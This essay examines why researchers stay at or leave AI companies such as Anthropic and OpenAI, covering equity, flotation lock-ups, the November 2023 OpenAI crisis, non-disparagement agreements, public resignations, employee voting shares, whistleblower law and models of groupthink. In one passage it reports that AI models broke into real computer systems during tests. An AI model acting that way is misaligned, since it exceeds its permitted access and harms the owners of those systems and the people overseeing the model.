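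The flow of engineers depends partly on the size of each company. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and all of them were equally likely to switch, four would move to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. A ratio of eight to one would then mean that an engineer at OpenAI was only twice as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. SignalFire said some of the movement was to be expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. SignalFire also invests in start-ups, so it has some financial interest in the idea that young companies attract the best people.

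Anthropic appears even further ahead in newer figures from the data firm Zeki, but these compare hires with departures, a ratio that mostly measures growth. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026. A company of 1,000 people that loses 50 and hires 1,100 has a ratio of 22, while one of the same size that loses 50 and hires 100 has a ratio of 2, although their staff are equally likely to leave.

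### When staying also pays

Even an accurate retention rate would not show why people stay. In a 2025 podcast with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Amodei credited both Anthropic's mission and the prospects for its equity.

The equity did extraordinarily well. Investors' most recent valuation of Anthropic was $61.5 billion when Meta began making its offers, and the company floated in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. Suppose that an employee with $4.1 million in unvested shares, which she would have forfeited by leaving, turned down $100 million from Meta. By the flotation, those shares would have been worth about $100 million. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime and each old one became a smaller part of the company.)

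By September 2025, investors had tripled Anthropic's valuation to $183 billion. A researcher with no interest in the mission could not have known that the shares would keep rising, but she had good reason to hope so and could have stayed for that reason.

It may be impossible to separate commitment to the mission from financial motives, even within one person. An employee who thinks that Anthropic has the best approach to building safe AI probably also thinks that customers will want to buy it. The same belief then makes her both loyal to the mission and optimistic about the shares.

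OpenAI's record is some evidence that rising equity alone does not keep staff. Its valuation rose about tenfold between early 2023 and early 2025, but it kept only two thirds of the recruits whom SignalFire followed. Anthropic kept more, and its employees' belief in the mission may be the reason. The difference could also reflect the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days, or the rise in Anthropic's shares, which was even faster than OpenAI's and began from a lower base.

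### Researchers who moved in 2026

By the summer of 2026, leading researchers were changing companies so often that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described the industry as a tightly connected ecosystem. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, went to Anthropic. Several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after arriving, some of them for OpenAI. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded start-up. She said the role was harming her health, and days later she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI.

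The departures from Meta suggest that a very large offer can attract people without keeping them. They don't show that belief in a mission would have kept those people, because researchers told Axios they also cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to work in their own way. Thinking Machines could not offer as much computing power as OpenAI, however sincere its founders were.

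A researcher who leaves one AI company for another may still be loyal to a mission that both companies profess, though not to her employer. Her move might be harmless to the public, or even useful if she joins the more careful company. But her old employer loses her just as it would if she had left for money.

Researchers leaving DeepMind also did not clearly prefer a company known for its mission. Zeki found that 25 per cent of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have very different reputations, but both pay extremely well.

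The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* describes how Amodei's reported worry that people were joining for the money drew a lot of mockery. The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company, and one developer said that nobody can test conviction while the pay is so high. That leaves Anthropic relying on interview questions such as the one about its stock going to zero.

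SignalFire's 80 per cent figure describes people who joined Anthropic by early 2023, when the company was small and its first widely available product was new. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February 2026 and 5,300 at its flotation, so more than half had joined in the previous nine months, when it was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The early recruits took a bigger risk than these later ones, and there is no reason to assume that both groups are equally attached to the mission.

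### What the flotation could reveal

Anthropic's employees held stock worth about $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, an average of $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. Holdings varied widely. At least 400 early employees had more than $100 million, while a projection cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) put only about 4,250 above $1 million.

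Two restrictions on this wealth affect loyalty differently. Shares vest, or become the employee's own, usually in stages over four years. She forfeits any unvested shares if she leaves, so vesting gives her a reason to stay. A lock-up prevents her from selling shares for a time after the flotation, but she keeps her vested ones wherever she works. When the lock-up ends, she can sell them, which makes it easier to live without a salary. SignalFire's two-year window is too short to capture what most people do when their first grant has fully vested.

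Companies could use these dates, along with changes in the share price and the mission, to tell belief from financial interest.

| Event | If money was keeping her | If belief was keeping her | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her last large grant vests | More likely to leave | Little change | The company may already have given her another |
| She becomes free to sell | More likely to leave | Little change | She may leave to pursue the mission elsewhere |
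| The share price falls but rivals' shares do not | More likely to leave | Little change | She may still be very rich |
| The company weakens its mission but its shares hold up | Little change | More likely to leave | Staff may disagree about whether it has |

The last row is the only one in which we would expect believers to leave first, and several employees of AI companies have resigned on principle. Testing the other rows requires vesting dates and records of share sales, which companies hold but outsiders cannot find on LinkedIn.

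It would also help to know where departing employees go. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026) warns that newly rich employees may leave to pursue other ventures, and cites a 2017 Federal Reserve study, *Going Entrepreneurial?* by Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie. The study used US census records and found that going public made employees more likely to leave for start-ups but no more likely to leave for established firms. It attributes this to new wealth making people more able to take risks. An Anthropic employee who sells her shares and leaves to start a safety charity has left for some reason other than lost belief in the mission, but one who joins a richer rival the week after her shares vest was probably not staying because of belief.

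Non-founder staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) adds that the founders can sell 29 per cent of theirs about 180 days after the debut, which would be May 2027. The first good evidence on who leaves once they can afford to should therefore come in 2027.

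Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that OpenAI plans to float later that year, so OpenAI could provide a comparison. Suppose that Anthropic's annual staff departure rate rises from 8 to 14 per cent after employees become free to sell their shares, while OpenAI's rises from 12 to 13 per cent. Industry-wide conditions would account for about one point of Anthropic's increase, and the freedom to sell might account for the other five. The estimate would be rough because both companies had already let some staff sell shares privately.

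Anthropic's shares have fallen since the company went public, but not by enough to test anyone's belief. They closed at $97.17 on the first day and $81.91 on 24 November, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that they fell another 8 per cent the next day. At the resulting price of about $75, the average employee would still have $40 million. The fall matters more to someone who joined that autumn and received all of her shares near the peak. But investors were selling AI shares generally, so a rival's offer of stock would also have looked less attractive. A better test would be a long decline at Anthropic while its rivals prospered.

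### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Each had a stake worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, so the pledges come to about $111 billion and would leave each founder with about $4 billion.

A pledge could make a founder care less about the share price, and so more willing to delay a model. Whether it does depends on how much she wants to give. Suppose she values a dollar for charity at g times a dollar for herself. After pledging 80 per cent, she values each extra dollar of shares at

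0.2 + 0.8g

If she doesn't care about charity, g is 0 and the pledge cuts the pull of the share price by four fifths. If g is 0.5, the pledge cuts it by two fifths. If a dollar for charity matters to her as much as a dollar for herself, g is 1 and the pull is as strong as before. The pledge has the least effect on the most sincere givers, who want the price to rise so that they can give more. They may find it easier to justify a risky launch because the profits would go to good causes.

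Until founders give away the shares they have promised, they gain or lose with the price, at least on charity's behalf. According to Novaknown's figures, each founder sold $280 million of shares at the flotation, a little over 1 per cent of their stake, and kept about 237 million shares. A one-dollar rise in the share price therefore adds about $237 million to each stake, $190 million of it for charity. To make the price matter less, a founder would have to sell the shares or give them to a foundation that sold them and invested the proceeds elsewhere.

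The founders could give away shares without losing control of the company. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that a special class of stock, held by a company the founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, though it carries no vote on the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This stock has no economic value. Amodei has written that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power, but the pledge covers only wealth.

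In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that employees had also promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic would match their gifts. Such a gift is better evidence of generosity than an answer in an interview, because it costs the giver money. But matching also means that each donated share raises more for the causes the donor supports, which gives a generous employee another reason to want the share price to rise.

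Suppose the tester holds the average $44 million in shares and thinks that reporting a flaw would delay a launch and lower the share price by 1 per cent. Reporting it would cost her $440,000, more than a year's base salary for most engineers. If she had pledged 80 per cent of her shares to charity, she would lose only $88,000 herself, but the charities would lose $352,000, and she might care about that just as much.

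Selling her shares would solve this problem more reliably than pledging them. Once she has sold, the share price no longer affects her, and she can afford to lose her job for reporting something unwelcome. An AI company could let its testers sell before other staff, or pay them in cash from the start. It would then lose much of its financial hold on them and find out how many stayed for the work.

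## When staff think their leaders have left the mission

An employee who stays for the mission rather than the money may turn against her leaders if she thinks they have abandoned the mission. This is bad for the leaders, who hired believers partly to avoid arguing with staff or watching them closely. If she is right, though, her opposition may still help the mission.

### Voice, exit and loyalty

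The economist Albert Hirschman, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Members can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, and so gives them more reason to speak up.

Suppose that working for a careful company is worth 10 to the tester, that a new policy of rushed launches lowers this to 6, and that a job elsewhere is worth 7. If she can't change the policy, she leaves. If objecting has an even chance of reversing it, staying to object is worth 8 minus the trouble it causes her, so she objects if that trouble is less than 1. If loyalty adds 1 to the value of staying in every case, she objects if the trouble is less than 2. Any further loyalty makes her no more willing to object, but it makes her stay and say nothing instead of leaving when the trouble would be more than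 2.

Hirschman argued that voice works best when leaders know that people could leave. AI researchers can make that threat more credibly than most employees. In the Brookings essay, a venture capitalist recalls an AI technologist saying that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about the organisation's conduct may go first, and those who remain are less likely to object.

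Leaving also solves less for a believer than for other employees, because a researcher who thinks her company is endangering humanity is in just as much danger after she resigns. This gives her a reason to keep campaigning from outside, or to stay in a job she dislikes in case she can prevent something worse. Hirschman wrote during the Vietnam War, when American officials who opposed the war often stayed in government hoping to prevent something worse. Their colleagues accepted them in the role of doubters and learned to discount what they said.

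### The departures that founded Anthropic

Anthropic itself began when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues in late 2020 to start a new company. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to build your own with people you trust. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason he left.

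Belief in the mission probably mattered a great deal to the founders, who gave up secure jobs at a well-funded company for one with no product. It is hard to separate from loyalty to one another, because they left with people they already knew well, and two of them are brother and sister. Money is a less likely motive, since in 2021 nobody could have counted on the fortunes that the flotation later brought them. Still, a founder receives a much larger share of a company than an employee does, so leaving was not purely a sacrifice.

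OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to object to its later decisions. Their departure also gave future dissenters somewhere else to work, which made a threat to leave OpenAI more credible. Whether the departure served the mission depends on whether a second company made the race to build advanced AI safer or only faster.

### OpenAI's staff and board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). In their letter, they demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

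The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital and other investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares and thought the sale had a 90 per cent chance of going ahead with Altman and a 20 per cent chance without him. His return would then add $1.4 million to her expected proceeds. She also risked little by threatening to leave, since Microsoft had publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who came.

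The sale cannot be the whole explanation. Given OpenAI's rate of growth, more than a third of the staff had been there less than a year and probably had little or nothing to sell. If 95 per cent of all employees signed, about 85 per cent of these newcomers must have signed, even if everyone who refused was a newcomer. Their shares would also lose value if the company collapsed, but they were not about to sell them.

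Loyalty to Altman and to colleagues was another motive. An employee who hesitated could see that almost everyone around her had signed the letter. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it.

Staff could also have signed because they believed in the mission. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. According to the staff's letter, the board had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI collapse "would be consistent with the mission". That position is defensible, since OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But an employee who believed that humanity needed OpenAI would have found it absurd. She and the directors could have wanted the same outcome but disagreed about whether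 the company had to survive to achieve it.

It is also unclear whether Altman's dismissal was a defence of the mission. Fortune describes safety concerns as reportedly part of the reason, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The staff knew even less at the time, because the board had explained almost nothing. Believers in the mission, friends of Altman and people waiting to sell their shares all had a reason to sign the letter, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many staff were believers. The episode does show that a united staff can defeat the board responsible for protecting the mission.

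### What it cost to criticise OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

Days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, but *Vox* later reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to do so. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

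Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, had refused to sign before any of this became public. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, although he kept them in the end. His refusal is much stronger evidence of belief than the letter of November 2023, because he expected it to cost him money. Leike's public criticism also damaged his standing with OpenAI, but he moved to another company that pays well, so his departure is weaker evidence of how much he would have sacrificed. Loyalty to a person may explain some of the other resignations, since people who had joined to work with Sutskever or Leike had less reason to stay once those two had left. Kokotajlo said he resigned because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders.

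The agreements also distort the evidence. If ten people leave over safety concerns and nine of them sign, the public hears from only one, and the other nine seem to have left for ordinary reasons. Outsiders therefore struggle to distinguish a company that buys silence from one whose staff are content.

Anthropic has faced a milder version of the same criticism. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. Severance is normally extra money, so departing employees who refused such terms would lose less than those who refused OpenAI's could have lost.

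In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to directors and regulators, and to let staff go public if other channels failed.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to check.

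The signatories asked for a way to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate halt. Google's staff had asked their company to give up the Project Maven contract, but a way of slowing every company would not require any of them to fall behind. Employees could sign the letter whether they cared mainly about the mission or about their shares. Leaders could agree with it too, and Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff were worried, but weak evidence that they had turned against their leaders.

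The signatories were also a minority. Even if they had all worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a quarter of its staff as of November. Many others may have agreed but kept quiet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer, and Nolan attributes this partly to the growing concern. But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken into real computer systems during tests, which would have been a reason to pause even without a letter. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

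### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in early September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

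He said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic staff, he said, understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon's charge against Anthropic is more troubling than his charge against OpenAI for anyone who hopes a mission-driven culture will keep a company safe. Better hiring and training might help with the problem he alleged at OpenAI, but if he was right about Anthropic, the hiring and training had already worked and the company was still doing what he considered reckless.

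Two senior colleagues who had not resigned agreed publicly with parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

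If Marks is right about seniority, the dissenters and their leaders largely agree about the danger. They disagree about what to do. Hubinger and Marks presumably think they can do more good by staying. Their posts are some evidence that Anthropic's staff can criticise the company openly. But both of them lead teams and would be hard to replace, so a junior tester could not safely assume the same treatment.

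Coxon seems to have acted against his financial interest. He had spent only three years in total at two companies, so he probably gave up some unvested Anthropic shares about ten weeks before the flotation. If he kept any vested shares, he would also have wanted the price to stay high. No one has reported that he left to follow a particular person. Belief is the most likely explanation, although one resignation cannot show how many colleagues agreed with him but stayed for their shares.

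Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's posts. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

It is hard to tell whether Coxon changed what the company did. In late October Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The training delay Anthropic announced on 30 November went somewhat further, but it came 12 weeks after Coxon resigned, and Amodei did not link it to any particular incident. Pressure from staff may have contributed to the delay. The company also no longer had to prepare for a flotation, which may have helped too.

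### What Anthropic's employees can vote on

Employees can exert power informally by resigning or posting online. Anthropic's October prospectus also describes a formal power, a class of stock that gives employees votes. The table compares this class with the company's other shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What its votes decide | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9% of the vote on general stockholder matters | Yes |
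| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including directors the Trust does not choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

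Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November, which is the point at which the prospectus said it would authorise Class E.

Employees cannot use Class E shares to choose directors, because the Trust and the founders elect the whole board between them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the matters employees do vote on as "specified protections". An earlier report by The Information described the planned shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, according to a Reuters summary in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

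Mowshowitz identified what may be the most important of these powers, which is that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. His wording implies that the founders cannot do this alone. If so, employees can block the founders from overruling the Trust, but they cannot overrule it without the founders.

This gives staff more power against the Trust than against their leaders. Suppose directors chosen by the Trust dismissed Amodei because they thought he was taking too many risks. The founders could ask employees to help overrule the Trust, and employees would face much the same choice as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, except that they could vote instead of threatening to resign. The tester could vote against the founders if she thought the directors were right, but her Class E vote would not help her if she thought the founders had abandoned the mission and the Trust had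 done nothing.

The Trust's original design gave this kind of power to investors. Its lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect stockholders. According to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, so outsiders could not check all of its terms.

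The founders could also fall out with one another. Any four of the seven decide how the Class F share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Employees who held Class A shares would then have some influence over general matters, alongside outside investors. Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*), which will slow any attempt to replace the board.

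None of these votes would stop an imminent launch. Executives and staff decide how to build and release Claude, the board supervises them, and the Trust has no authority over daily management. A law professor told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release. OpenAI's staff have no vote either, but they know which committee they would have to convince.

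The Brookings essay suggests that AI staff could demand more, such as a board representative or a works council, which is a formal body that advises executives on behalf of employees. Either would let staff object before the founders and the Trust were in conflict.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

A tester who fears losing her job for reporting a flaw gets no help from votes, but several laws give her some protection, depending on what she reports and to whom.

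| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| California's general labour law | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Government agencies, or people in the company with power to act |
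| The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against investors | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |
| The EU's AI Act and whistleblower directive | People who work in the EU | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, matters most to the tester because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. It forbids the company to punish her for a protected report or to make her sign a contract that prevents one. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to senior officers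 and directors.

The law sets a high threshold, however. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A flaw that helped someone make a biological weapon would probably qualify, but one that gave thousands of users slightly dangerous medical advice probably would not, because the harm would not come from a single incident. An engineer on another team who noticed the weapon-related flaw would lack this protection, since assessing such risks is not her job. She could still rely on the general labour law, but only if she reasonably suspected that the company was breaking a law.

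When Anthropic went public, its employees gained another way to report concerns. If the company told investors that it tested its models thoroughly and a tester knew that it did not, she could report this as suspected fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law would protect her because the company may have misled its shareholders, even if the model endangered no one.

Senator Chuck Grassley proposed broader federal protection in May 2025. His AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if it had broken no law.

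California's frontier AI law does not protect someone who takes her concerns straight to the public, as Coxon, Hubinger and Marks did. A tester who reports a dangerous flaw to the attorney general is in a much stronger legal position than one who describes the same flaw on social media. But the attorney general's office would need enough expertise to judge the flaw, and would have to judge it before Friday.

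## Groupthink and resistance to criticism

Whistleblower laws help an employee who has already decided that something is wrong. In a company whose staff believe strongly in its mission, she may never reach that conclusion, or she may keep it to herself because everyone around her seems to disagree. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink.

### Janis's theory and the tests of it

In 1972 Janis compared American foreign policy decisions that ended badly, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, with ones that went better, such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He defined groupthink as the way people think when they belong to a close-knit group and want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He thought cohesion was the main cause, but that it did harm only in combination with other conditions, such as isolation from outside opinion, a leader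 who announces a preference early, the lack of a settled way to compare options, or an outside threat.

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, lists the eight symptoms that Janis identified. The right-hand column suggests how each might appear in an AI company.

| Symptom | In an AI company |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Staff assume that a dangerous model could not get past their tests |
| Collective rationalisation | Someone finds an innocent explanation for each worrying result |
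| Belief in the group's own morality | Staff think a launch must be acceptable because they mean well |
| Stereotyped views of outsiders | Staff regard every rival as reckless |
| Pressure on dissenters | A manager asks the tester whose side she is on |
| Self-censorship | The tester leaves her doubts out of her report |
| Illusion of unanimity | Nobody objects in a meeting, so everyone concludes that everyone agrees |
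| Self-appointed "mindguards" | A colleague keeps a critical report from reaching the leaders |

Two 1998 reviews of groupthink research found mixed results. James Esser found more support for Janis in case studies than in laboratory experiments. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis pointed out that few researchers had tested the whole theory, and that tests of its parts often failed to confirm them. Case studies are weaker evidence than experiments here, because a historian who knows that a decision ended in disaster can usually find some of the eight symptoms in the records.

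In the experiments, cohesion alone does little harm. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of non-cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis expected. Directive leaders did more harm, because their groups discussed fewer options. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Brian Mullen and colleagues found that groups tended to make worse decisions when their cohesion came from members liking one another, and better decisions when it came from commitment to the task. In experiments that Turner, Pratkanis and two colleagues published in 1992, cohesive groups made poor decisions when they also faced a threat to their image.

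A shared mission seems closer to commitment to a task than to friendship, so hiring believers need not produce groupthink. The findings on leaders and on threats to a group's image are less reassuring for AI companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Dario Amodei's essays, memos and talks to staff have established "a constellation of beliefs". Employees therefore know what he thinks before he takes questions. They also read public accusations that their work could kill people, which are a very serious threat to the group's image.

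### When denial spreads

Janis described groupthink without explaining why sensible people would go along with it. Bénabou's model explains how each member of a group can come to ignore bad news because the others do, even when no one pressures them.

People in the model care about what will happen and about how they feel while they wait to find out. Denying bad news lets them stay hopeful for longer, but they then make worse decisions. Suppose a company is developing a new AI model. With probability q the early signs are good, and the project is worth θ_H to each employee if everyone keeps working on it. Otherwise the signs are bad and it is worth θ_L. A share α of each employee's payoff depends on her own work, and the rest depends on her colleagues' work. If θ_L is negative, carrying on after bad news hurts everybody.

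Suppose q = 0.8, θ_H = 1, θ_L = −1 and α = 0.5, and the signs turn out to be bad. An employee who accepts this stops working on the project, while one who denies it continues and loses 0.2 from effort and 0.5 from the harm her own work does, or 0.7 in total. The table shows how good a future she expects in each case.

| | Her colleagues accept the bad news | Her colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
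| She accepts it | 0 | −0.5 |
| She denies it | 1 | 0.6 |
| Relief from denial | 1 | 1.1 |

If her colleagues accept the news, they stop too, and she can face the truth without expecting any harm. If they deny it, facing the truth means expecting them to do her 0.5 of damage that she can't prevent. Her own denial is a little less comforting in a group that habitually ignores bad news. She expects 0.6 instead of 1, because she knows that good news might be bad news she has suppressed. But denial still brings more relief overall, because it also spares her from expecting the damage. If her feelings while waiting have a weight of 0.67, denial is worth 0.67 to her when her colleagues are realistic, which is less than the 0.7 she loses by it. When they are in denial, it is worth 0.74, so she joins them.

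The same people can therefore end up all facing the truth or all avoiding it. For some range of weights, this happens whenever

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The left side, 0.4 in the example, is the comfort people lose by knowing that they tend to fool themselves. The right side, 0.5, is the harm that colleagues in denial do to each person. If only 30 per cent of each employee's future depended on her colleagues, the right side would fall to 0.3 and the group would no longer have two possible outcomes.

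Optimism does not spread in this way when θ_L is positive, meaning that the group still does best if everyone carries on after a setback. Colleagues who ignore the setback then benefit each employee, which makes it easier for her to accept. Bénabou calls this group morale, and adds that the same "can-do" spirit may help a start-up but endanger it later, once its projects can do serious harm.

Giving staff shares makes their future depend more on their colleagues, which makes collective denial more likely. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension savings in company stock. Most of them never moved the money, although they could have at nearly any point. Collective denial is also more likely when people can't escape the danger by leaving, as with an AI researcher who fears for humanity and would be no safer if she resigned.

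Denial also tends to spread downwards. Leaders' mistakes hurt employees more than employees' mistakes hurt leaders, so employees have more reason to deny a problem when their leaders do. A leader who faces bad news makes it easier for everyone below to face it. Amodei's public warnings about AI should help, at least with bad news about AI in general, but bad news about Anthropic's own strategy is harder for a leader to accept.

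Bénabou had no direct measurements of denial inside a company and relied on official inquiries and studies of markets, including one of the American housing bubble. In that study, middle managers who worked on mortgage securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak. Many of these managers evidently believed in the boom themselves.

### Why doubters enforce norms

Some employees privately accept the truth but behave as if they didn't. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, explain this without assuming self-deception. People want colleagues who share their beliefs, because they depend on those colleagues' decisions. They can't see beliefs, so they judge by behaviour, which gives anyone who wants to be hired, promoted or trusted a reason to act like a believer. Believers also criticise people who break the norm, and others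 can see who criticises and who doesn't. A doubter who stays silent might give herself away, so she joins in.

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees think AI would be more dangerous in any rival's hands. Of the 40 who doubt it, 30 act as if they agree and 10 voice their doubts, so 90 people appear to agree. Over two years, 30 of the believers leave, and recruits who keep their doubts quiet replace them. Now only 30 people believe the claim, but 90 still appear to. Li and Van den Steen show that a norm can in principle survive even when nobody believes in it any more, because no one can be sure what the others think.

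They expect such norms in attractive organisations, where exclusion would be a serious loss, and for behaviour that requires little sacrifice. Both conditions fit an AI company that pays well and where the norm is to nod when someone calls a competitor reckless. They also expect conformity mainly from people who are easy to punish, and less from those whose beliefs are beyond doubt. Nobody would have doubted that Evan Hubinger cared about safety when he criticised Anthropic's lack of a plan for superintelligence, but the same words from a new engineer might sound like disloyalty.

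Conformity also reduces what an employer gains from a strong culture, because a manager who can't tell believers from people who are pretending can't safely stop checking either group. The theory remains largely untested. Li and Van den Steen illustrate part of it with a simple model and argue the rest informally.

A norm whose reasons no longer apply does the most damage where circumstances change quickly. In 2002 the sociologist Jesper Sørensen compared firms in many industries, using ratings of the strength of their cultures. In stable industries, firms with strong cultures performed more consistently from year to year than other firms, but this advantage disappeared in volatile industries. Sørensen explained that a strong culture helps people carry out and refine what they already do, but makes it harder for them to see that they should be doing something else. He measured the consistency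 of financial performance, not safety. Still, few industries have been as volatile as AI, and a view of OpenAI that Anthropic's founders formed in 2020 may be a poor guide to OpenAI in 2026.

### The argument for getting there first

Anthropic's strategy depends on that view. The company warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic but builds it anyway, arguing that others would otherwise build it with less care.

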